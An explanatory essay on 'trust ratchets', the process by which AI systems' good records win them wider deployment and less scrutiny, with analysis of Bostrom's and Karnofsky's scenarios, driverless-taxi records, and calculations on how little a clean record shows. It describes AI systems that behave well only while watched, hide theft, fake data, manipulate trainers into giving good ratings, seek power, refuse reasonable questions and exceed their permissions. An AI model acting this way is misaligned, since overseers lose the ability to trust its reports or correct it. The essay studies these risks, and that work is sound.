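# Trust ratchets in AI scenarios: how early good behaviour leads to wider deployment and less scrutiny

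## What a trust ratchet is and what the storyline assumes

A trust ratchet is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's good behaviour earns it more autonomy and less scrutiny, and people find these changes harder to reverse than to make. Suppose an office assistant program built on a language model starts by drafting emails for a manager to read and send. The drafts are good, so after a month the manager lets the program send routine replies itself. Nobody complains about the replies. By the summer it is matching invoices to orders and paying suppliers, and the manager, who used to read every draft, glances at a weekly total. Each step followed from the success of the one before, and nobody ever considered whether the program should control the company's bank account.

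Several well-known stories about advanced AI going wrong depend on versions of this sequence, including those by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky (2023) and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. "Trust ratchet" is a label for what the stories have in common, though they mostly use other words. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft post by the AI Futures Project, distinguishes "trust-handoff", where AI systems could do people serious harm if they chose to and people rely on them not to, from "decision-handoff", where the systems make the decisions in practice even if a person still signs them off. The group expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

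One commenter on the draft found the terms imprecise. The commenter pointed out that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but that hardly means the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. That doubt counts against treating the handover as a single event, but it fits a ratchet fairly well, since the office manager made several small decisions, none of which felt momentous.

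The phrase can mean nearly the opposite in computer security. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), written for the internet company Cloudflare, uses "Trust Ratchet" for a control that can only narrow an AI's permissions during a task. For example, once the AI has read protected data, the control might cut off its access to outside websites until someone authorises a new task.

### The five links

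*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. *Hidden misalignment* is a gap between an AI's aims or habits and the intended ones that ordinary testing and use do not reveal. The office assistant might have picked up a habit of treating any invoice with a known supplier's name as approved. While the assistant only drafts emails, the habit has no effect, so nobody can observe it. In some scenarios the flaw is more deliberate, and the system behaves well because people are watching.

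*Autonomy* is how much an AI may do without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 reported incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that whoever deploys an agent sets this level, so the same model can run with a person approving everything or almost nothing. *Integration* is how far other systems, jobs and decisions depend on an AI. It can grow without any increase in autonomy. A firm that plans its cash around the assistant's forecasts depends on the assistant even if it cannot spend any money. *Scrutiny* is the checking of an AI's actions by people or other software.

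With those terms the storyline comes apart into five links:

1. Good behaviour is seen.
2. People read it as evidence of alignment.
3. Autonomy and integration grow while scrutiny falls.
4. The change is hard to reverse.
5. A hidden flaw grows in consequence.

The story depends on all of these assumptions. If the assistant's early work is poor, the manager has no reason to extend its powers. If the manager takes good drafts as evidence only about drafting, the assistant doesn't get access to the bank account. If the manager adds checks as the assistant's powers grow, someone will probably notice the habit with invoices at the first odd payment, and if the manager can take the powers back in an afternoon, the damage stops there. If the assistant has no hidden flaw, the firm has bought a good product, and giving it more powers does no harm.

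Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it may seem. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, lists three grounds for trust: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). People often infer one from another. In the storyline, they infer purpose from performance. The assistant has done what the manager wanted, so they conclude that this is what it is trying to do. An autopilot's designer could at least state its purpose, but developers do not write a language model's aims into it line by line, so people have to rely more on what they infer from its performance.

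An administrator can usually revoke an AI's permission in seconds, but giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill to do it. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, distinguishes how work is arranged, which a manager can change quickly, from the skills and habits that arrangement has produced. Heydari cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, but did worse than a control group once it was taken away. A tutoring interface built on the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this harm. People can therefore lose some of their ability to take work back, and how much they lose depends on how they used the AI.

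Another obstacle is that permissions outlive their purpose. Wang and colleagues put 44 of their 695 incidents in this category. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer gave a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro, which worked with the engineer's high-level permissions. Production changes normally needed approval from two people, but those permissions let Kiro skip that step, and it knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon then tightened its review requirements. The episode supports the idea that old permissions linger, but it is also some evidence that people can take them back. The incidents come from public databases of failures and controversies, so they cannot show how often people reduce an agent's permissions in time to prevent a failure.

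### When more trust is reasonable

It can still be reasonable to trust a machine more after it has worked well. People treat new colleagues the same way, and checking their every email indefinitely would waste a manager's time. The dispute is about when a machine's good record in one job is evidence of how it will behave in the next.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do. People can rely on a machine too much or too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. A ratchet consists of permissions and checks, which are behaviour, so the useful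 standard for it is *calibrated trust* in the sense of reliance that matches how dependable a system is in the conditions where people will use it. *Overtrust* is reliance beyond that. Lee and See also describe trust by its specificity, which is high when a person judges each function of a machine separately and low when they judge the machine as a whole. The office manager's trust has low specificity, because the AI's record with email became a reason to let it handle payments.

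Suppose the assistant has sent 300 emails without an error, and the emails are independent samples of the same kind of work. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. This bound does not apply to payments, which are different work, or to emails from somebody trying to trick the assistant.

The value of checking also depends on how much damage an error would do. If a check costs c and reliably catches errors, and an error has probability p and does damage L, then checking is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than c. A clean record is a good reason to lower p, and so to check less. But moving from emails to payments raises L, perhaps a thousandfold, and makes the old estimate of p doubtful. A manager who lowers p because the emails went well, and forgets that L has risen, will check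 too little even though the decision seems reasonable to them.

Breast-cancer screening is an example of human checking being reduced with proper evidence, gathered from the work the AI would actually do. In the MASAI trial, which Heydari describes, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and also helped them find cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists worked without AI. AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44.3 per cent with a similar rate of cancer detection, and the follow-up found that it detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. Heydari notes that the effect of sustained use on the radiologists' own skills is a separate question.

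### Why people might go too far

Authors who expect overtrust invoke commercial, competitive and psychological mechanisms, often all together.

Autonomy is commercially attractive because an agent that stops for approval at every step saves little labour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a core benefit of agents is that people need to specify less, and that developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, treating oversight as a separate matter. Testing an agent across long tasks also costs far more than testing single answers. Wang and colleagues add that practitioners often have to choose between approving each step and letting an agent run and report at the end. Customers who bought the agent to save labour will probably choose to let it run.

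Competition may lead a firm or government to grant an AI autonomy despite having doubts, because it expects a rival to do so. The AI Futures Project's post describes an extreme version, an arms race in which leaders put AI systems in charge of research and strategy because the alternatives look worse. This mechanism doesn't quite fit the storyline, because if competition alone is enough, autonomy can grow without anyone having concluded that the AI is aligned. The outcome may be just as dangerous, but good behaviour would then play a smaller part in it than it does in the stories.

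The psychological mechanism is usually called *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a machine less because it has been reliable. It can reduce scrutiny while the official rules stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Extra checkpoints may not help because, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), overseers who receive verification requests too often may end up approving by rule of thumb. Overseers also lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

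Most of this extends older research on automation to AI agents, and there is less direct evidence about the agents themselves. Wang and colleagues found only five high-autonomy incidents in which users had come to depend on a system's judgment or let their supervision lapse. But incident reports seldom cover attention that declines slowly over months, so the small number may reflect what journalists record rather than how often this happens.

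### What a scenario can show

A narrative scenario is a story about the future, often with dates and invented companies. It can show a path in which each step could plausibly follow from the last. A reader who believes that no sensible organisation would give up control can then look for the step at which a sensible organisation would have refused. The story cannot show that the path is likely, and vivid detail makes it harder to judge how likely it is.

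The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), tested the point on 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause for it.

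The same logic applies to the five links. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link times the probability of each later link given those before it. If each of these probabilities were 80 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, the chain's would be about 33 per cent, and it can never be more probable than its least probable link. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the links may support one another. For example, a firm that has cut staff to save money has both widened the AI's role and made it expensive to go back. Many different stories also share these five links, so any one story, with all its dates and characters, can be improbable even if it is much more likely that some trust ratchet ends badly.

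Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that two prominent accounts of AI gradually eroding human control, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, hardly anyone organises against the trend or changes their mind about it. Jedlička regards his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, and they do not establish that resistance would be strong enough. They do show when to look for resistance to a trust ratchet, which is after something has visibly gone wrong.

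Real cases can test the links one at a time. Some of the most useful involve no AI, and a Space Shuttle has no aims to be misaligned, so its history bears mainly on how people respond to a run of success. For each case the question is which links it supports and which it contradicts, on roughly these terms:

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour is seen | A long period of use with few visible failures | Frequent visible failures from the start |
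| People read it as evidence of alignment | Those who grant autonomy give the good record as their reason | They grant it for other reasons, or while distrusting the system |
| Autonomy and integration grow while scrutiny falls | More actions take effect without effective review | Review by people or software keeps pace with the new powers |
| The change is hard to reverse | Powers survive a failure, or withdrawing them is slow and costly | People withdraw powers promptly and the work carries on |
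| A hidden flaw grows in consequence | A flaw that early use did not reveal does more damage because of the added powers | The flaw was already known, or does no more damage than before |

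## Bostrom's 2014 story and the record of driverless cars

Bostrom's story begins with ordinary machines, so its first half is fairly easy to check. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), available online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines AI systems gradually taking over trains, cars, household and factory robots, and military vehicles. Most of this goes well, but there are occasional serious accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement by the AI. In the public argument that follows, some people call for tighter regulation, while others call for better-engineered systems with more common sense that make fewer tragic mistakes. A few predict catastrophe, but the industry keeps its momentum.

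So development continues. Cars with smarter navigation have fewer accidents, and military robots with better aim do less unintended damage. People conclude that, generally, the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Bostrom makes this conclusion respectable by having people draw it from accident statistics rather than armchair philosophy.

The scene then moves to a group of researchers building a "seed AI", a general system that can improve itself. They test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. It behaves well, and their confidence rises as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still thinks the project dangerous now has five things against her:

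- Earlier alarmists predicted intolerable harm from robots and were wrong each time, and automation has mostly turned out safer than human operation.
- There is a clear trend for smarter systems to be safer, which seems to bode well for one smarter than any before it.
- Large industries have a stake in the technology, governments see it as important to their economies and armies, and prestigious scientists have built careers on it.
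- Researchers have pursued human-level AI for the better part of a century, and they will not throw the work away when it is about to succeed.
- The sandbox tests have gone as well as they could.

The researchers let the AI out, and the result is disaster.

Of these handicaps, only the trend and the sandbox tests are evidence about how the new system will behave. The failed alarms damage the doubter's credibility but don't show whether she is right this time. The vested interests and the sunk investment would push the project forward whatever the evidence showed, so they belong with the fourth link of the storyline, the difficulty of going back.

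### Why the trend could reverse

Bostrom's explanation is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this reversal the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own aims without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. It may have planned this all along, or it may only have become clever enough to meet its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted.

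A simple model, which is not Bostrom's own, shows why extrapolation would mislead people here. Suppose the harm that a system does, H, depends on its ability, c, and has two sources:

H(c) = E(c) + M(c)

E is harm from mistakes, such as failing to notice a truck, and it falls as ability rises. M is harm that the system does competently, in pursuit of an aim nobody intended. Suppose M stays at zero until the system can get its way against the people in charge of it. Until then, accident statistics measure only E. An analyst who fits a line to them will correctly find that harm from mistakes is falling, and each further year of data will narrow the margin of error around the slope, but none of the data will be informative about M.

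The argument establishes only that a falling accident rate cannot rule out a large M. It does not establish that M exists, or that it would stay invisible until it was too late. A system with unintended aims might act on them clumsily while it was still weak, and get caught. Accident figures would then include some odd incidents that did not look like mistakes, well before the point of no return. Bostrom's story requires the system to go from being too weak to try anything to being strong enough to succeed, without a long period of failed attempts in between. The system might avoid such a period by understanding its own position well enough to wait. Much of the disagreement about his scenario is about how likely that is.

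The people in the story also reason both from less intelligent versions of the seed AI to more intelligent ones and from cars and drones to a completely different kind of system. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has very low specificity, since they take a good record in one sort of machine as a reason to trust AI in general.

### How Waymo's service grew

Driverless taxis are a good test of the early part of the story. The largest body of evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo widened its service in stages, and in California it needed permission for most of them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and for commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission must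 also authorise passenger services.

Waymo started tests without a driver in Phoenix in 2017. In October 2018 it received California's first permit for driverless tests, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) gave Waymo and a rival, Cruise, permits to charge the public for autonomous services. Waymo then opened driverless services to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and a limited service in Austin in 2024.

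Waymo did not offer freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025, although the 2018 permit already allowed tests on highways with 65 mph limits (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A year later the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway service, while other journalists counted 15.

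This looks like the first half of a trust ratchet, although a slow one in which an official approved many of the steps. We can't tell from the order of events what persuaded those officials, but Waymo does use its safety record as an argument. When the DMV enlarged the area where its cars could operate, the company was citing its own figures on serious injuries, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) goes straight from the crash figures to saying that the cars should be "deployed everywhere". When that article appeared on 24 June 2026, Waymo had stopped all its freeway rides because cars kept driving into construction zones.

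Waymo says it makes its own decisions more carefully. Before releasing a new version of its driving system, it prepares a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. After release, it uses the crash record to check that process. It also says that a good record builds confidence that the service will have similar results in new areas, which is a modest form of the inference in Bostrom's story.

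### What the safety record measures

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That rate is 82 per cent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95 per cent lower.

Waymo's crash figures come from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They then raise the human injury figure, because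 the police never hear of an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Even without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data for others to check.

There is also an independent estimate. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit body that insurers fund, went through the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 of these. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers and the injury crash rate 81 per cent below it, close to Waymo's own result. The figures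 for single cities agree less well:

| Area | Injury crashes, through June 2026 (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The columns cover different years and different kinds of crash, since IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. These differences can matter a lot, as they do in San Francisco. Still, two groups using different methods found a large overall reduction, and it is hard to argue that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where they have mostly driven.

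The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than people is much better than the evidence that each smarter version is safer than the last, which is the trend Bostrom's lesson concerns. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, whichever version of the software was driving. This is statistically sound, because serious crashes are rare and splitting the data would leave too few in each group. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Earlier figures help only a little, because the cities and the methods have changed too. An analysis of 22 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco found 73 per cent fewer injury incidents, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*, and an earlier edition of Waymo's own page already gave the reduction as about 82 per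 cent.

Two other gaps turned out to matter in 2026. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so its headline figures apply only to surface streets. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Yarin and Anand (2026) point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. They were mainly concerned with the safety of passengers and passers-by, but their point also applies to a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone.

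### When permission was withdrawn

The first big reversal came in San Francisco in 2023. Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) reports that robotaxis gained full access to the city that August. San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). That same month, after a Cruise car struck a fire engine, the DMV halved the number of driverless cars the company could run, which had been 300 (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023).

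On 2 October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the person still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of this movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the suspension also covered driverless testing and had no end date, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

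The DMV acted within 11 days of getting the footage, but it might have taken much longer if it had relied on Cruise alone. People at Cruise, not the driving software, kept the second movement from the DMV, so a machine's failure can stay hidden even when the machine cannot hide it.

Waymo has had more reversals, but less dramatic ones. In December 2025 it filed a recall because some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo owns the cars, so such a recall usually means a software update across the fleet. The update may not have worked, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations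 happened after Waymo had deployed the update. Another recall, in May 2026, covered 3,791 driving systems that could slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026).

Freeway construction zones caused the most trouble. Waymo identified at least 13 cases of its cars driving into closed sections, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The company paused freeway rides nationwide and issued a recall in June. It began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

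The problem also recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate case, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their use there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. Its city-street services continued.

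Waymo then filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no permanent fix at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn lane closures, so those incidents would not have raised its crash rate.

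### How the storyline fares

The taxis support the first link and part of the third. People saw a long run of mostly good driving, and the service grew from one city to more than a dozen. The record gave Waymo a strong case for expansion, though nobody can say exactly how much it influenced regulators. The fleet apparently kept growing through the difficult year, since the May recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems and the November recalls covered 4,488.

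Scrutiny did not fade as the storyline requires, and in California it increased. New state rules in 2026 set stricter criteria for permits and standards for remote staff, and widened data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. Emergency officials can now order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Federal monitoring is weaker. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its rules for reporting minor crashes, which was arguably sensible, because companies had been reporting cars that scraped their undercarriages while turning into car parks. But companies still do not have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers the number. IIHS president David Harkey considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

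The fourth link fits the record least well. The DMV removed Waymo's freeway permission two days after the last incidents in the recall documents, and the company went further than the order required. Going back was easy, but for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. Waymo could stop freeway driving and keep the rest of its service running. Its passengers could take a slower route or call a human driver, and no hospital or power station depended on the service. A city that had let its buses and ordinary taxis disappear would find the same decision much harder.

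There is some support for the fifth link. The cars' tendency to misread freeway closures could do little harm while they stayed on city streets, but it became dangerous when they carried passengers on freeways. Years of freeway testing had not prevented this. After the first pause, Waymo restored the service with a fix that failed, and construction workers were again at risk by October. The reversals were quick, but at least once trust also returned quickly.

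None of this contradicts the events in Bostrom's passage, which include accidents, calls for regulation and the industry's recovery from them. But the record of driverless taxis does not support the passage's general lesson about AI. California's officials revised their trust one type of road at a time. They did not treat good driving on city streets as sufficient evidence about freeways, let alone about AI in general.

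### From cars to systems with more power

Regulators could correct their mistakes about Waymo partly because its software does not seem to have driven well in the city in order to gain access to freeways. When a car enters a closed lane, it has misread the situation or prioritised the wrong thing, and it will probably do so again in similar conditions. Past driving is therefore a fair sample of future driving as long as the roads and the software stay much the same. When the roads change, the company can collect a new sample. After the November ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who could take over if the car made a mistake.

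The system in the second half of Bostrom's story differs from a driverless car in a way that more testing of this kind would not fix. The people in charge need to know how likely it is to cause harm when it has enough power to resist them, but they have only observed it without that power. If it can tell the two situations apart and has a reason to behave differently in them, its good behaviour under supervision is not a sample of the behaviour they care about. Nobody can act as the specialist behind the wheel either, because as long as somebody can take over, the system does not yet have that power. Researchers could try to deceive it about its situation or examine how it reaches its decisions, but those would provide different kinds of evidence from a good record.

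Regulators would also get fewer warnings in Bostrom's story. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway sections or lanes at least 24 times in 2026, and the company and regulators learned something from each case while the possible damage was limited to one stretch of road. Trial, failure and withdrawal works when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive. If an AI's first serious failure happened only after it could prevent its own removal, even regulators as quick as California's would have had nothing to act on beforehand, and might be unable to act afterwards.

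## Karnofsky's 2023 story of falling incident counts

In Bostrom's story, the seed AI behaves perfectly until its makers release it, so the doubter cannot point to any misconduct. Doubters have much more evidence in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), which imagines AI systems that lie and steal, and developers who respond each time they catch them. The number of incidents falls, and people cite the decline to argue for building and deploying more powerful systems. Karnofsky thinks the details are very unlikely to match the future, but the story is his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risk of misalignment.

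### Faults, fixes and worse faults

The first systems in the story do ordinary work such as customer service. They give customers false information, explain how to do illegal things, or insult people. Some refuse to answer reasonable questions because their developers have penalised harmful answers heavily. The developers set up situations that tend to provoke these faults, penalise the system when they occur, and reinforce better answers. As far as anyone can tell, this works well. Some people conclude that the market takes care of safety, since a company needs its product to be safe to sell it.

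Later, an AI is often about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. Companies start giving AIs open-ended instructions, such as to find a profitable trading strategy, and train them further on whatever gets good results. The faults are now more serious. AIs fake data to show that a new algorithm is an improvement, and people sometimes use the algorithm for a while before they find out. AIs told to make money break into other people's bank accounts. Others form relationships with their trainers and manipulate them into giving good ratings.

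Developers respond as they did before, by training against the behaviour and simulating more situations where it might occur. Incidents become rare again, but in the story this is mainly because the AIs have learned to avoid detection. A system that used to steal whenever it had the chance now steals only when nobody is likely to find out. The penalties also encourage AIs to plan further ahead. If developers punish a theft they discover months later, a system does better by considering what people might discover in that time. It would do best if nobody could ever punish it, which is why Karnofsky thinks this kind of training could push AIs towards taking control.

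Companies then deploy AI throughout the economy. AIs manage large firms' finances, help politicians draft laws, and direct drone fleets, and other AIs do much of the work of building these systems. The strongest warnings come only after this deployment. Researchers get better at examining the inside of AI systems, and they often find hints that a system is seeking as much power as it can get without people noticing. Critics call these interpretations unreliable. An AI steals a huge sum from a bank, and the bank's own AIs turn out to have disabled its security system. Many people call for a halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have greatly improved on the AI behind it and the economy depends on AI even more. Eventually AIs run companies and whole countries.

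Ordinary engineering could prevent some of these faults. If a separate program runs the tests on a new algorithm and records the results, the AI cannot fake the data. A bank can let an AI propose trades without giving it the means to carry them out. These arrangements cost money and slow the AI down, which companies will accept while the AI is unreliable. After two years without an incident, somebody will probably question whether the separate program is still worth paying for. A trust ratchet could therefore remove the safeguards that make the story seem avoidable.

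### The argument over the chart

The story centres on a debate between two people at an AI company, whom Karnofsky calls A and B. A is pleased that the company will soon be able to build a model ten times as big as the best existing one. B worries about licensing it to military and financial customers. A used to worry too, but now thinks the safety training has been a great success. B replies that the company's own specialists spent about a week analysing an AI that had stolen money, and they could not explain how or why the theft had happened.

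A then points to a chart showing that concerning incidents have plummeted, with fewer of them as the AIs become more powerful. A argues that if the trend continues, a big enough model should essentially never have one. B suggests the AIs may instead be getting cleverer and more patient, so people no longer catch them. When A asks for evidence, B replies that the burden of proof is on the company. It could be exposing the whole world to catastrophe, so it should have evidence that the risk is low before it goes ahead.

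B is right about who should have to produce the evidence, but A's request is still fair, because B's explanation fits any chart. B would cite rising incidents as a warning and suspects concealment when they fall, but can't consistently treat both as reasons to be more worried overall. A's argument has a similar weakness, since the chart would look the same whether training had removed the bad behaviour or merely hidden it. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, expects this kind of stalemate, and thinks the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same observations for years.

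A's projection also assumes that incidents fall because the models are more capable. Research on real models gives some reason to doubt this. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared how often different models cheat in tests and concluded that this depends substantially on how developers trained them, not just on capability. If so, a more powerful model with different training could easily cause far more incidents than A projects.

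People now make A's case about real systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) counts it as good news that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later had record-low rates of such incidents.

The rest of the debate suggests that A is motivated by competition as well as misplaced trust. B proposes regulation, tighter security and a bigger budget for safety research, and A rejects each because competitors would get ahead, so A might well have deployed the model even without the chart.

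### Armstrong and Lear

Karnofsky has names for the two ways A could be wrong and explains them more fully in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*.

The *Lance Armstrong problem* is the difficulty of telling whether developers have made an AI safe or just good at hiding what it does. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times, in a period when officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career and had run an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. If an AI seems less deceptive after a change in its training, it may deceive people less, or it may do so more skilfully. It may also have become better at judging when people would catch it, and behave well only then. Karnofsky points out that this last result could be useful, because such a system would have to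 behave well most of the time if companies audited enough real work.

The *King Lear problem* is that how someone behaves under supervision may not predict how they behave once they have power. In Shakespeare's play, the king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it. Armstrong was breaking the rules all along, so a better drug test could have caught him. But Lear could have watched his daughters constantly before he gave up the throne and seen nothing wrong, because they had no reason to mistreat him yet. Bostrom's researchers face the same problem when they test the seed AI in its sandbox.

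Karnofsky compares the King Lear problem with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out how the engines' "defeat device" operated. Neither method transfers easily to AI. Nobody should test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to overpower people, and researchers still understand only parts of what happens inside a large model.

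### What a clean record is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much confidence A should draw from a clean record. Suppose that A starts out 60 per cent confident that an AI is aligned. A sees a 35 per cent chance that it is openly flawed, meaning that it misbehaves whether or not anyone is watching, and a 5 per cent chance that it is flawed but behaves well while people watch. An openly flawed AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting through the company's checks without an incident, and the other two kinds are certain to get through.

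By Bayes' rule, A should multiply each starting probability (the prior) by the chance of a clean record, then divide by the total, which is 0.685:

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a clean record | Product | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60% | 1 | 0.600 | 88% |
| Openly flawed | 35% | 0.1 | 0.035 | 5% |
| Flawed but well behaved while watched | 5% | 1 | 0.050 | 7% |

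A is right to feel better, because the chance that the AI is flawed in either way has fallen from 40 per cent to about 12 per cent. But the whole improvement comes from mostly ruling out open flaws. Alignment is still 12 times as likely as a hidden flaw, the same as before the checks. The probability of a hidden flaw has even risen slightly, because making open flaws less likely makes both remaining possibilities more likely.

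A second clean record would raise A's confidence in alignment only slightly, to about 92 per cent, and further clean records would leave it there. A would assign nearly all of the remaining 8 per cent to a hidden flaw, which is more dangerous than an open one. People will probably catch an openly flawed AI while it is still answering customers' questions. An AI with a hidden flaw does its damage after people stop watching, and A may well treat the clean record as a reason to stop.

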